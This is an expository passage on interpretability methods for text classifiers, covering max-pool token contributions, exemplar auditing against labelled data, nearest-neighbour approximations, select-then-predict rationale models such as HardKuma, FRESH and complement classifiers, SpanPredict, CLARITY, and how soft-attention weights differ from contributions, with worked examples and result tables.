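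A second test, which doesn't use masking, joins pieces of text from different classes and measures how much of the positive credit for each class falls on the piece from that class. Chance would give 50%. B-cos did best on news topics (87.92% against 84.48% for DecompX) and on hate speech (77.57% against 67.17% for Shapley sampling). On film reviews, it was slightly behind Shapley sampling, at 70.43% against 71.29%.

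Relying on fewer words can also strengthen a model's bias. Among the hate-speech test examples containing the word "black", 49.0% had the positive label. The standard model gave that label to 52.9% of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 to 56.9%, and a version with B = 2.5 to 73.5%. The scores may make this bias easier to spot.

Even here, a word's contribution depends on the other words. The contribution of "good" is its initial vector multiplied by its part of W(x), and the network computes W(x) from the whole text, including "not". Deleting "not" would therefore change the contribution of "good", so "not" may affect the prediction partly through the score for "good". In contrast, models that delete words before encoding rule out any influence from the deleted words, because those words never enter the encoder.

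## Can a word's score be checked against labelled examples?

One way to check a word's score is to find the word that the model treats as most similar in a collection of labelled documents, then see how the model scored that word and what label its document had. Schmaltz calls this exemplar auditing. If the classifier marks "informations" as an error, a teacher can look up the closest training word and see whether its sentence was labelled as faulty.

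He added this second kind of explanation because different sets of weights can give a network the same outputs, and because models with similar sentence scores had marked very different words. He concludes that attention-style scores are useful but not sufficient, and that each prediction should also be linked to labelled data.

### Finding the nearest labelled word

The method stores a vector for every token in the collection. It contains the values of all M filters at that token, before the ReLU and the max pooling:

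r(n) = (h(1,n), h(2,n), …, h(M,n))

In the main model, each entry holds a token's vector of 1,000 numbers, along with the token's document, its token score, the document's label and, if there is one, the token's own label. When a word is split into several pieces, Schmaltz averages their vectors. His collection for error detection consists of the FCE training sentences. It would hold roughly 440,000 words if those sentences average about 15 words each, as in the development data.

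For a new token n, the search computes its Euclidean distance to every stored token k and takes the smallest:

distance = √( Σₘ (h(m,n) − h(m,k))² )

The audit then keeps a positive prediction only if the new token and the matched token both score above zero and the matched token comes from a positive document. A stricter version uses the matched token's own label instead of the document's, where annotators have supplied one. Both versions can only remove positive predictions, so recall can't rise.

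In the min-max model, the nearest match for "informations" is the same word in "would like to tell you all the informations you need to know", at a distance of 34.0. The nearest match for "at" in "giving an answer at this question" is "at" in "I'm going to reply at your question", at a distance of 63.3. The matches can also help explain a miss. For "are" in "There are some informations", the nearest match is the correct "are" in "there are three things which I would like to tell you", so the model seems to treat the pupil's "are" as part of an ordinary "there are" before a plural.

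Two tokens can be close together and still have very different scores, because a token's score depends on whether it won any filters. In "The plot was dull", the vector for "dull" is (2.0, 0.8, 0.1) and its token score is 2.5. If the review contained a second "dull" at (1.9, 0.7, 0.1), the two would be only 0.14 apart, but the second would win no filters, so its token score would be the bias alone, −0.5. If a new "dull" matched the second one, the audit would reject a correct mark.

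### What the audit removes

The table shows the audit's effect on the FCE test sentences for the three versions of the width-1 model.

| Training | Precision before → after | Recall before → after | F0.5 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 47.67 → 56.79 | 36.70 → 26.74 | 44.98 → 46.37 |
| Sentence labels, then min-max | 54.87 → 63.88 | 29.10 → 20.03 | 46.62 → 44.43 |
| Word labels | 75.00 → 85.17 | 31.40 → 21.86 | 58.70 → 53.93 |

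In all three cases, the audit raises precision by nine or ten points and lowers recall by about as much. The published figures imply that it discards about 40% of the marks each time. A third of the discarded marks were correct for the model trained on sentence labels, and most of them (59%) were correct for the model trained on word labels. The audit suits a teacher who wants few false alarms and can accept missing more errors.

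### Adding news sentences to the collection

The audit helps much more on the mixed test set of essays and news. Here Schmaltz could also add the 50,000 news training sentences to the collection without retraining the model. The first four rows use the model trained on the essays' sentence labels.

| Model and collection | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 21.84 | 36.65 | 23.76 |
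| Audit against essays | 29.19 | 26.74 | 28.66 |
| Audit against essays and news | 56.39 | 23.52 | 44.07 |
| Stricter audit, with word labels | 75.98 | 18.51 | 46.87 |
| Retrained on essays and news, no audit | 26.64 | 40.13 | 28.56 |
| Retrained, audit against essays and news | 47.10 | 26.55 | 40.79 |

Adding the news sentences to the collection raised F0.5 to 44.07, while retraining on them gave only 28.56. Using the collection also has a practical advantage, because someone can add or correct labelled examples in minutes and see the effect at once.

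However, the test favours this approach. Every news sentence in the collection has a negative label, so the audit rejects any mark whose nearest match is a news word, whether or not the mark is right. The test treats every news sentence as correct, so rejecting a mark there always counts as right. The result shows that the filter values separate news from learners' essays well, but not that the audit can recognise errors in news, where it would probably reject marks on real mistakes too.

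The gain on film reviews was smaller. The model trained on original reviews had a word F0.5 of 11.2 when Schmaltz tested it on edited ones. Auditing against original reviews raised this to 15.8, and auditing against edited reviews raised it to 18.3, so more than half of the audit's gain did not require edited reviews. Training on both kinds of review gave 22.0 without an audit.

### Replacing the score with eight neighbours

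The audit keeps the model's own score and only decides whether to accept it. Schmaltz also built an approximation that computes a new score from the K nearest labelled tokens:

approximate score = β + Σₖ wₖ · (tanh(sₖ) + γ·Yₖ)

Here sₖ is the token score of neighbour k, and Yₖ is +1 or −1 according to its document's label. For the model trained on word labels, Yₖ is the neighbour's own label instead. The function tanh squeezes any score into the range from −1 to 1. The weights depend on the distances dₖ and add up to one:

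wₖ = exp(−dₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

Only β, γ and τ have to be learned. The table gives invented neighbours for an example in which K is 3, β is −0.2, γ is 0.5 and τ is 5.

| Neighbour | Distance | Weight | Token score | Document label | Weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.55 | 3.0 | +1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.37 | 1.0 | +1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.08 | −12.0 | −1 | −0.11 |

The terms sum to 1.18, and adding β gives 0.98, so the approximation marks the word. A reader can see that two similar words from faulty sentences outweighed a more distant one from a correct sentence.

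Schmaltz fits the three numbers to the model's own outputs, not to the annotators' labels. He fits them on half of the development data and uses the other half to choose the version whose sign differs least often from the model's. He tried 1, 3, 5, 8 and 25 neighbours and chose 8, because 25 was only marginally better for some models and 8 are easier for a person to inspect. Weighting all 8 equally worked about as well, so their relative distances matter little here, but he prefers the distance weights because they rank the neighbours.

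The approximation is meant to reproduce only the sign of the score. Its output is always within 1 + |γ| of β, so it can't match a token score of −12. The approximate scores also don't add up to the document score, even after correcting for the bias, so they can't replace the contributions in decomposing the prediction.

The next table shows how often the signs agree on 14,867 development tokens, and the F0.5 of both models on the FCE test sentences. The middle column estimates how often a rule that marks nothing would agree with the original, assuming the original marks the same share of words in the development data as in the test data.

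| Training of the original | Same sign (%) | Marking nothing (%) | F0.5, original | F0.5, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 94.3 | about 88 | 44.98 | 47.04 |
| Sentence labels, then min-max | 96.5 | about 92 | 46.62 | 48.14 |
| Word labels | 97.0 | about 94 | 58.70 | 57.71 |

The two models agree on 94 to 97% of words largely because both leave most words unmarked. Compared with marking no words at all, the neighbour-based approximation cuts disagreement with the original by about half. When the original's marks are treated as the correct answers, the approximation's F0.5 is only about 76. The approximation is about as accurate as the original when both are compared with the annotators' labels, but it doesn't always mark the same words.

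### What a large distance indicates

A large distance to the nearest match means the collection has nothing much like the new word. The prediction may still be right, but the labelled examples give little support for it. Schmaltz tested this on the mixed essays and news, with only essays in the collection. He set the distance limit to the average nearest distance among development tokens on which the approximation agreed with the model. For the model trained on sentence labels, the limit was 31.0 for unmarked words and 47.6 for marked ones. He also required the approximation to agree with the sentence label of the nearest match.

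These conditions raised the approximation's F0.5 from 26.3 to 42.6 but kept only 9% of the words. Requiring a large enough output instead raised it to 46.5 and kept 44% of the words, so distance was the less efficient filter for this model. Applying both filters raised it to 67.4 but kept only 5% of the words. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because each filter leaves a different mixture of errors and correct words.

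A distance limit can also reject a good match. In the min-max model, the limit for marked words was 53.3. "Informations" passed at 34.0, but "at" failed at 63.3, although its match, "reply at your question", contains much the same mistake.

We can also use word-level limits to decide whether to trust a whole document's label. Schmaltz accepted a film review's label only if about 10% or more of its tokens passed both limits. Accuracy was 96.2% on the 78 reviews that qualified, compared with 92.8% on all 488. On Twitter messages, which differ greatly from the training reviews, accuracy was 81.4% on the 576 that qualified, compared with 77.8% on all 4,750. When he also required roughly 5 to 15 passing tokens, only one message remained.

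### Later versions move towards whole documents

*Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations* (Schmaltz and Rasooly, 2022) develops these limits into a rule for when to withhold a classifier's prediction. The method replaces the network's output with a version of the approximation that uses 25 neighbours. For each new case, it counts how many neighbours in a row, starting from the nearest, have the label that the approximation predicts and were predicted correctly. This count, q, runs from 0 to 25.

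In a task on protein structure, where the tokens are amino acids, accuracy was 57% when q was 0 and 96% when q was 25. Distance mattered much less once q was known. When q was 25, accuracy was 96% for the nearer half of the data and 94% for the further half.

The rule first lists the classes that it can't exclude and rejects the case if more than one remains. It then gathers held-out cases with the same predicted label, the same q and a similar distance. If m of these n cases were predicted correctly, the estimated accuracy is (m + 1)/(n + 1) if the new prediction is right and m/(n + 1) if it is wrong. The rule rejects the case if the lower figure is below 90%. With 920 correct out of 1,000, the lower figure is 91.9%, so the rule accepts the prediction. The guarantee assumes that the held-out and new cases in each group come independently from the same distribution. A change of subject or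 style can break this assumption.

On the mixed essays and news, the approximation detected only 27% of the real errors. The strictest version accepted only 5% of all words, but among those it detected 92% of the real errors. On Twitter messages, accuracy rose from 79% to 95%, with 29% of the messages accepted.

The method keeps a separate prediction for each word only in the tasks where Schmaltz and Rasooly trained on token labels. For film reviews and Twitter messages, it matches one vector per document, so a close match identifies a similar document but doesn't show which words made it similar. Neither setting tests the most important case for the max-pool decomposition, where word scores come from document labels alone.

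The next version gives up word positions altogether. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces the softmax with a function that also depends on the labelled examples. With two classes and a document score s, it gives

probability = 1 / (1 + (2 + q)^(−d·s))

Here q is again the number of consecutive correct matches, but without the limit of 25. d runs from 1 for an exact match in the training data to 0 for a document further away than any in the held-out data. For a document score of 2.2, the softmax gives a confidence of 0.90. With q at 20, the new function gives 0.999 when d is 1, 0.66 when d is 0.1, and 0.5 when d is 0. For a given set of scores, the examples change the confidence but not the predicted label, unless d is 0 and the classes tie.

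Schmaltz tested this on two language models with frozen weights, the smaller of which was Phi-3.5-mini. With this model and a target accuracy of 95%, the method accepted just over two-thirds of film reviews and was right on 99% of those it accepted. On Twitter messages, a similar classifier with a softmax accepted about 10% but was right on only 85% of those. The new method avoided these mistakes by accepting fewer than 1% of the messages, and it was right on all of them.

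The document vector in these experiments combines the average of the final-layer vectors with the vector at the last position. No token provides a filter's maximum value, so the max-pool decomposition doesn't apply. Schmaltz suggests that returning to max pooling might make better use of the data and would allow word-level scores again, but storing a vector for every position takes too much space for long texts. He leaves this to future work.

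### What a match explains

A close match shows that the filters respond similarly to two words in their contexts, but not which input words caused the response, because self-attention has already mixed the context into each vector. The min-max model marks "in" in "has been booked in Palace Hotel", and its nearest match is "in" in "I would prefer to be accommodate in log cabins". Both sentences use "in" after a passive or attempted passive verb, and both are about accommodation, so the match can't show which similarity matters. The model trained on word labels doesn't mark "in", and its nearest match is also a sentence about log cabins, but one that uses "in" correctly. That suggests the topic has some effect, but confirming it would require changing the words or tracing the vector back through the encoder.

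Non-identifiable weights also affect the matches. Suppose someone multiplies one filter's weights and bias by ten and divides its weight in the linear layer by ten. Every document score and contribution stays the same, but differences on that filter now count ten times as much in the distances. For "dull" at (2.0, 0.8, 0.1), a stored word at (2.0, 0.8, 0.6) is nearer than one at (1.2, 0.8, 0.1), with distances of 0.5 and 0.8. After the third filter is rescaled, the distances are 5.0 and 0.8, so the other word becomes the nearest match. Two networks with identical predictions and identical last-layer contributions can therefore select different examples. The examples still add labels that a person can check, whichever network selected them.

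The nearest-neighbour approximation poses a further problem because it is a second model. Its weighted sum explains its own predictions exactly, but it explains the original model's predictions only where the two agree. According to Schmaltz, they disagree more often when one of them is wrong. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the approximation is least reliable for explaining the original model's mistakes, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an explanation must cover those too.

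Schmaltz and Rasooly remove the mismatch by using the approximation in place of the original, so the weighted sum is the actual last step of the prediction. But the network still computes the distances and the neighbours' scores. A teacher who asks why a neighbour scored 3.0, or why it was the nearest, still has to ask how the encoder combined the words.

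## What changes if the hard choice is made among the input words?

Max pooling chooses among vectors that the encoder has already mixed, so a word can affect the document score even if its own vector is not the maximum for any filter. A select-then-predict model makes the choice earlier, among the input words. Its selector takes the text as input and assigns each word a 1 or a 0. Its classifier then computes the document score from only the words assigned a 1.

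Suppose the selector keeps "not good" from "The plot was not good". Self-attention in the classifier can then mix only those two words, and nothing from "The", "plot" or "was" can reach their vectors. In general, if z(i) is the selector's choice for word i,

document score = F(the words with z(i) = 1)

where F is the classifier. If two texts leave the same words after the deletion, they get the same score, however much the deleted words differ. The max-pool decomposition offers no such guarantee.

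Like any selection, however, the mask doesn't measure how much each word contributes. If "not good" scores 3.0 for an unfavourable review, the split between "not" and "good" is unknown. A word's contribution is known only when the rationale is a single word, because the whole score apart from the bias must then come from that word.

Adding Schmaltz's layer of filters and max pooling on top of the classifier's encoder could show how much each kept word contributes. A deleted word would contribute nothing, and its information could not enter another word's vector. A contribution could still be credited to the wrong word, but only within the rationale.

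A single mask also can't show which of several labels a word supports. Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019), in *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*, give the example of a hotel review that calls the room large, clean and close to the beach. The word "room" bears on the ratings for the room, the cleanliness and the location. With hard masks, each rating needs its own model, so they gave every word a soft weight for each rating. A word can then count toward several ratings, but hard masking's guarantee that excluded words can't affect the prediction is lost, because words with low weights still reach the classifier.

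### Training the selector by sampling

The training data has labels only for documents, so the selector has to learn from the classifier's errors. But unlike max pooling, a choice between 1 and 0 has no usable slope for gradient descent.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, got around the problem by sampling. Their selector computes a probability of keeping each word and then draws a mask at random. Their task was to predict ratings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each mask has a cost:

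cost(z) = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (number of words kept) + λ₂ · (number of switches between keeping and dropping)

The second term keeps the rationale short and the third favours phrases over scattered words. Training tries to minimise the average cost over all possible masks, but their beer reviews have 145 words on average, and a text of that length has about 4 × 10⁴³ masks. The score-function gradient, also called REINFORCE, estimates the slope from a few samples instead:

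slope of the average cost = average of [cost(z) × slope of log p(z)]

where p(z) is the probability of drawing mask z. This only requires the slope of the probability, which changes smoothly, and not the slope of the choice.

Suppose the selector keeps "dull" with probability 0.6, which it computes as σ(a) from a score a. The loss is 0.2 with "dull" and 1.5 without it. The slope of log p(z) with respect to a is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the sample includes the word and −0.6 if it doesn't. A sample with "dull" gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and a sample without it gives 1.5 × (−0.6) = −0.90. Their average, 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × (−0.90) = −0.312, is the correct slope of the expected loss. Because the slope is negative, training raises a, which makes the selector more likely to keep "dull".

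Individual samples are very noisy, though. A sample that keeps "dull" makes the selector slightly less likely to keep the word next time, even though keeping it was the better choice. Lei and colleagues report that their selectors chose poorly in the first passes through the data and became precise only after a period of exploration.

### A random choice with a slope

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the coin toss with a distribution that they call HardKuma. It can produce exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. For each word, the selector computes two positive numbers, a and b, that set the shape of the distribution. The model then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and transforms it:

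k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l)·k

z = t, cut off at 0 and 1

The first line gives a sample k, strictly between 0 and 1, from the Kumaraswamy distribution. The second stretches the range to run from l, slightly below 0, to r, slightly above 1, which turns k into t. The third sets z to 0 if t is below 0, to 1 if t is above 1, and to t otherwise. With a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, a draw of u = 0.1 gives k = 0.036 and t = −0.057, so z is 0. A draw of 0.5 gives z = 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives t = 1.076, so z is 1. With these settings, about 16% of draws give exactly 0 and 21% give exactly 1.

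The randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on the selector's weights, so gradient descent can follow the slope from the error through z to a and b whenever z lies between the two ends. The expected length of the rationale is exactly the sum over all words of 1 − P(z(i) = 0), which has a slope everywhere. Lei and colleagues had to try different values of λ₁ to get rationales of a suitable length. Bastings and colleagues set a target length, and training raises the penalty while the expected length is above the target and lowers it while it is below.

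Both groups tested their models on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In 994 reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss each aspect. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences marked for the relevant aspect. Each method selected 13 or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
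|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Words with the most soft attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Sampled mask (Lei and colleagues) | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| HardKuma (Bastings and colleagues) | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

Lei and colleagues also found that even when the selector kept only a few words, the error in the predicted ratings was close to that of a model given the full text. In a second task, finding similar questions on a help forum, a version that kept about 12% of each question's text had a mean average precision of 54.6, compared with 53.0 for the whole text. Deleting text probably helped because long questions contain many irrelevant details.

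The HardKuma model doesn't always make a hard choice. After training, it checks for each word whether 0, 1 or a value in between is most likely, instead of drawing at random. When the shape parameters are a = b = 0.5, a value in between is most likely, and the word enters the classifier at about 0.53 of its normal strength. The guarantee then covers only the words at exactly 0, and readers can't assume that the classifier received a highlighted word in full.

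### Training the two parts separately

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) presents a simpler method called FRESH, which needs neither sampling nor a special distribution. Any scoring method, such as attention weights or gradients, can rank the words of each training text. A threshold then selects a snippet, and a new classifier trains on the snippets with the ordinary document labels. The snippets are chosen before this training starts, so no gradient has to pass through the choice. The threshold also sets the snippet length, so training doesn't need a length penalty balanced against the error.

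The scores in the first step, such as attention weights, don't have to explain the first model faithfully, because the second model receives only the snippet. The contributions from a max-pool decomposition could also serve as scores, and for "The plot was dull" they would select "dull". The paper tests variants with attention and gradient scores. It also includes a small user study in which people judged how readable the snippets were and tried to assign the labels from the snippets alone.

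### How a comma can carry the label

The guarantee concerns the classifier, but the selector reads the whole text. In the extreme case, the selector can work out the label by itself and pass it on through its choice of words. Take these two reviews:

| Review | Word kept | Document score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot was dull, and I left. | the comma | 3.0 | unfavourable |
| The plot was gripping, and I stayed. | the full stop | −3.0 | favourable |

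If every review contains both marks, the selector can keep the comma when the review is unfavourable and the full stop when it is favourable. The classifier then only has to learn that a comma means "unfavourable". Its probability for the correct label is 0.95 in both cases, so the loss is about 0.05, and the rationale is a single punctuation mark. A model that instead kept "dull" in unfavourable reviews and "gripping" in favourable ones, with the same probabilities, would have the same loss and rationale length, so the training objective does not favour it.

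The guarantee still holds here, since the classifier received only the comma. The comma is also enough to reproduce the prediction, so the rationale scores perfectly on sufficiency, and a max-pool decomposition of the classifier would correctly credit the comma with the whole 3.0. Yet changing "dull" to "gripping" would reverse the label, because the selector would then keep the full stop. The rationale does not show this reasoning, which happened in the selector.

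In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2024) call this problem a dominant selector, citing a 2021 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. It can also take a less obvious form. For "The plot was dull, but the acting was superb", a selector could settle on a label and then keep only "dull" or only "superb". Either word looks like good evidence, and an annotator might well agree with it, but the classifier never had to weigh one against the other.

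The results on beer reviews can't rule this out, because a word counts as correct if it is in a sentence about the right aspect, and a comma from that sentence would presumably count too. The rationales that Lei and colleagues print consist mostly of descriptive phrases and adjectives, so their selector probably didn't use a code as crude as punctuation, but the one-sided choice remains possible. In Bastings and colleagues' model, the position of a kept word could also stand for a label, because the classifier receives a vector of zeros in place of each dropped word.

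FRESH trains the classifier separately from the model that scores the words, so the scores aren't optimised to help the classifier. The choice of words can still reveal the label by accident. If the first model's attention weights happened to fall on commas more often in unfavourable reviews, the commas would reach the second model, which would learn to use them to predict the label.

Correlated labels can mislead in a similar way without any code. In the beer data, the ratings for different aspects have an average correlation of 63.5%, so words about taste help predict the smell rating. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

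### Adding a classifier for the discarded words

In 2019, Yu and colleagues proposed adding a complement classifier as a remedy. This third network is trained to predict the label from the words the selector discarded, while the selector is trained to make its predictions wrong. In the example, the complement classifier would receive "The plot was dull and I left." and could easily classify the review as unfavourable, so the selector would be penalised unless it also kept "dull". The comma would then be superfluous, and the length penalty would favour dropping it.

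According to Brinner and Zarrieß, adding a complement classifier solves the problem only in part. In a mixed review, the selector could keep both "dull" and "superb", leaving no evidence for the complement classifier, and also keep a comma to signal which word should prevail. The complement classifier also changes the purpose of a rationale. The selector must now keep both of two equally damning words when one would otherwise be enough, so rationales grow longer when a text repeats its evidence.

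The complement classifier also helps against a second problem, interlocking. Early in training, the selector keeps nearly random words and the classifier learns to predict from them. The classifier may then do worse on better words that it has rarely received, so training doesn't push the selector toward those words. Other researchers have addressed this by using one encoder for the selector and classifier, so that both respond to similar features, or by training several selectors at once.

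### One Transformer that labels and selects

Brinner and Zarrieß removed the separate selector. Their model is a single Transformer that reads the full text and classifies it from the CLS token's final-layer vector. In the same pass, it computes a mask value between 0 and 1 for every token and class. To encourage whole phrases, each token i has a strength w(i) and a width s(i), and it also affects its neighbours:

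mask value of token j = σ( Σᵢ w(i) · exp(−(distance from i to j)² / s(i)) )

A token with a strength of 3 and a width of 4 adds 3.0 to its own sum, 2.3 to the next token's and 1.1 to the one after that.

Training the mask requires two altered versions of each text. The first blends each token's input vector towards an uninformative vector, such as that of a padding symbol, with more blending for tokens with lower mask values. The second blends tokens with higher mask values more. The loss is low if the model predicts the correct class from the first version but not from the second. Further penalties keep the mask short and smooth. Because the blending is gradual, the loss is differentiable and training needs no sampling.

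The classifier trains only on unaltered texts, which prevents the mask from using a code to pass it the label. For example, the classifier never learns to treat a comma as a label, so a mask that kept only the comma would have a high loss. However, the model loses the select-then-predict guarantee that the prediction depends only on the selected words. The classifier reads every word, and the mask is an additional output that describes the prediction without limiting it. The mask values also aren't amounts that each word contributes to the document score, since they can't be negative and don't add up to it.

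They tested the model on 2,000 film reviews and on the titles and abstracts of 954 papers about invasive species, which experts had sorted by the hypothesis each paper addresses. Both sets include passages that annotators marked as evidence. Each table cell gives the result for the film reviews, then for the abstracts. Agreement is the F1 between the annotated tokens and the same number of top-scoring tokens.

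| Method | Classification F1 | Agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling on a standard classifier | 0.965 / 0.748 | 0.426 / 0.320 | 0.827 / 0.515 | −0.029 / −0.083 |
| Selector and classifier | 0.930 / 0.675 | 0.508 / 0.270 | 0.210 / 0.303 | −0.024 / −0.050 |
| The same with a complement classifier | 0.955 / 0.722 | 0.465 / 0.286 | 0.354 / 0.403 | 0.003 / 0.023 |
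| Single model (Brinner and Zarrieß) | 0.975 / 0.710 | 0.527 / 0.415 | 0.803 / 0.565 | −0.006 / 0.066 |
| Model trained on annotated evidence | 0.980 / 0.730 | 0.626 / 0.509 | 0.638 / 0.396 | 0.001 / 0.005 |

The ordinary selector-classifier pair has good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, as expected from an objective that rewards a short, sufficient rationale and ignores the words left out. Adding the complement classifier raises comprehensiveness on both data sets. The single model raises it much further, and its rationales match the annotators' more closely than those of either multi-part model. On film reviews, it scored 0.527, slightly below the 0.534 of the best method without annotated evidence, a network that learned to imitate another method's explanations.

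The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because its mask is trained by keeping and removing tokens, which is close to what comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure. Brinner and Zarrieß make this point about Shapley sampling, but it also applies to their own method. Both measures also depend on the classifier, which is different in each multi-part model.

Accuracy is harder to judge. The single model did slightly better than the standard classifier on film reviews and worse on the abstracts. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute both differences largely to variation between training runs. They had also chosen the version of each model that gave the best rationales, rather than the best classification. However, their results suggest that select-then-predict models lose some accuracy by deleting words, since the selector and classifier pair scored 3.5 points below the standard classifier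 on film reviews and 7.3 points below it on the abstracts.

### Spans whose scores add up

*SpanPredict* (Subramanian, Engelhard and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that selects a few spans, or stretches of consecutive words, gives each a signed score, and adds the scores to get the document score. The scores show how much each selected span contributes.

For each span, one softmax computes the probability that the span starts at each token, and another does the same for the end. The model adds up the start probabilities from the left, which gives the probability that the span has started by that token. It adds up the end probabilities from the right in the same way. The product of the two sums is high for tokens inside the span. After the model has scaled these products to add up to one, they serve as the weights r(t) of an average over the token vectors e(t). With the same learned weights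 w for every span,

score of span j = w · (sum over t of r(j,t)·e(t))

document score = sum of all span scores

In "The plot was dull", suppose a span starts at "was" with probability 0.25 and at "dull" with probability 0.75, and always ends at "dull". The products are 0.25 for "was" and 1 for "dull", so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If w · e(t) is 0.5 for "was" and 3.0 for "dull", the span scores 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.5. The formula therefore also splits a span's score among its tokens, although Subramanian and colleagues report only whole spans.

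The sum is exact, but the model chooses words with a softmax, which never gives a probability of exactly zero, so words outside the span keep a small weight. The vectors it selects among also contain a little context, since they come from filters over two, three or five neighbouring words. Subramanian and colleagues avoided an LSTM because its vectors can carry information from anywhere in the text, which would make a span hard to interpret. They note that BERT's vectors would also fit their design, but a span's score could then depend on words far outside it, as a position's score can in Schmaltz's model.

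Without further constraints, the spans came out long and overlapping. An added term in the loss rewards a high value of

entropy of the average of the spans' weights − average entropy of each span's weights

Entropy is low when the weight lies on few words and high when it is spread out. Two spans that cover the same single word give 0 − 0 = 0. If each covers a different single word, the result is 0.69, the maximum for two spans. A setting in this term controls how strongly it favours short spans over separate ones.

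The comparison model was the same network with max pooling instead of spans, so it is close to Schmaltz's classifier without BERT. Using spans lowered the area under the ROC curve by at most about 6% on film reviews, food reviews and children's clinical notes. This area measures how well the scores rank positive documents above negative ones. For notes of children later diagnosed with autism, some span settings did as well as max pooling or slightly better.

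To check the scores, three people rated sampled spans on a five-point scale. The span scores rose with the ratings for both kinds of review and for notes about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but the differences weren't statistically significant for autism or asthma. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the model may have found risk factors unfamiliar to the doctors who rated the notes, but they hadn't yet tested this. The sample was also favourable to the model, because it included only spans whose sign matched the document's correct label. The study therefore leaves open how often a span counts towards the wrong label, and whether people would agree with its score when it does.

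### A hard choice with amounts for concepts

*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents CLARITY, which combines a hard mask with a layer of concepts. The mask keeps about 20% of the tokens. A small network turns the average of their vectors into 50 or more numbers between 0 and 1, each meant to stand for an idea a person can understand. The classifier predicts the label from these numbers. Training uses the straight-through method, which applies the 0/1 mask to compute the prediction but calculates the slopes as if the mask were smooth.

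During training, CLARITY runs the whole text through a Transformer before applying the hard mask, so the kept vectors already contain information from the dropped words. An optional connection also passes the CLS token's vector directly to the classifier. CLARITY is therefore closer to max pooling than to a select-then-predict model, except that every feature uses the same kept tokens.

One of the paper's tests is consistent with such leakage. When Bailleux and colleagues masked the unselected tokens in the input, the prediction stayed the same for 92% of news articles but only 85% of film-review sentences. If the classifier had received only the selected words to begin with, masking the others could have changed the prediction only by changing the selection. In 42% of the failures, the model had relied on context outside the rationale, and in another 31% the rationale lacked a word that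 modified a selected word.

The hard choice barely reduced accuracy. With the smaller BERT as its encoder, CLARITY scored within 0.2 points of ordinary BERT on four data sets. On news articles, for example, CLARITY scored 90.8% and ordinary BERT 91.0%.

The amounts belong to the concepts instead of the words. To measure a concept's effect, Bailleux and colleagues set its value to 0 or 1 and recorded how far the predicted probability moved. In their analysis, the ten most active concepts were all active in the same 20 examples. In four of five test cases, changing any one of these concepts barely moved the probability, and in the fifth, the result was the same whichever one they changed. The concepts seem to act as a group, so the measured effect of one is a poor measure of what it contributes, and a worse measure of what the words that activated it contribute.

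## How do hard-attention explanations compare with soft attention?

Soft attention can split a document score among tokens as exactly as max pooling can, provided the layer after the pooling is linear, but the two methods divide the credit differently. People often mistake the attention weights for contributions.

### Soft attention can also give an exact sum

Let a(n) be the attention weight of token n, t(n) its final-layer vector and v the weights of the linear layer. The classifier pools the vectors and then multiplies the result by v, but multiplying each vector by v first gives the same total:

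document score = v · (a(1)·t(1) + … + a(N)·t(N)) + b

= a(1)·(v·t(1)) + … + a(N)·(v·t(N)) + b

Token n therefore contributes its weight a(n) multiplied by its value v·t(n). The table gives invented numbers for the unfavourable review "The plot was dull".

| | The | plot | was | dull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Value | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 | |
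| Contribution | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

"Dull" contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, more than eight times as much as "plot", which contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that "plot" decided the label. They also couldn't tell that "The" counts slightly against the label. Reversing the sign of every number in v would change the sign of every contribution without changing the weights.

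As with max pooling, a contribution isn't the effect of removing the word. Suppose someone drops a token's vector and rescales the remaining weights so that they again add up to one. If S is the total of the contributions,

fall in the score = a(n) · (v·t(n) − S) / (1 − a(n))

Dropping "dull" lowers the score by 0.59, which is close to its contribution. "Plot" contributes positively, but dropping it raises the score by 1.28 because the weight of "dull" then rises from 0.20 to 0.67. A word with a large weight and a small value lowers the average.

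### A non-linear layer breaks the sum

Rei and Søgaard pass the pooled vector through another layer before computing the sentence's score. Each unit in this layer applies tanh, which limits its output to between −1 and 1, so the words' separate effects no longer sum to the unit's output. Suppose one unit receives 2.0 from "informations" and 0.5 from "are". Its output is tanh(2.5) = 0.99, but the two inputs on their own would give 0.96 and 0.46, a total of about 1.4.

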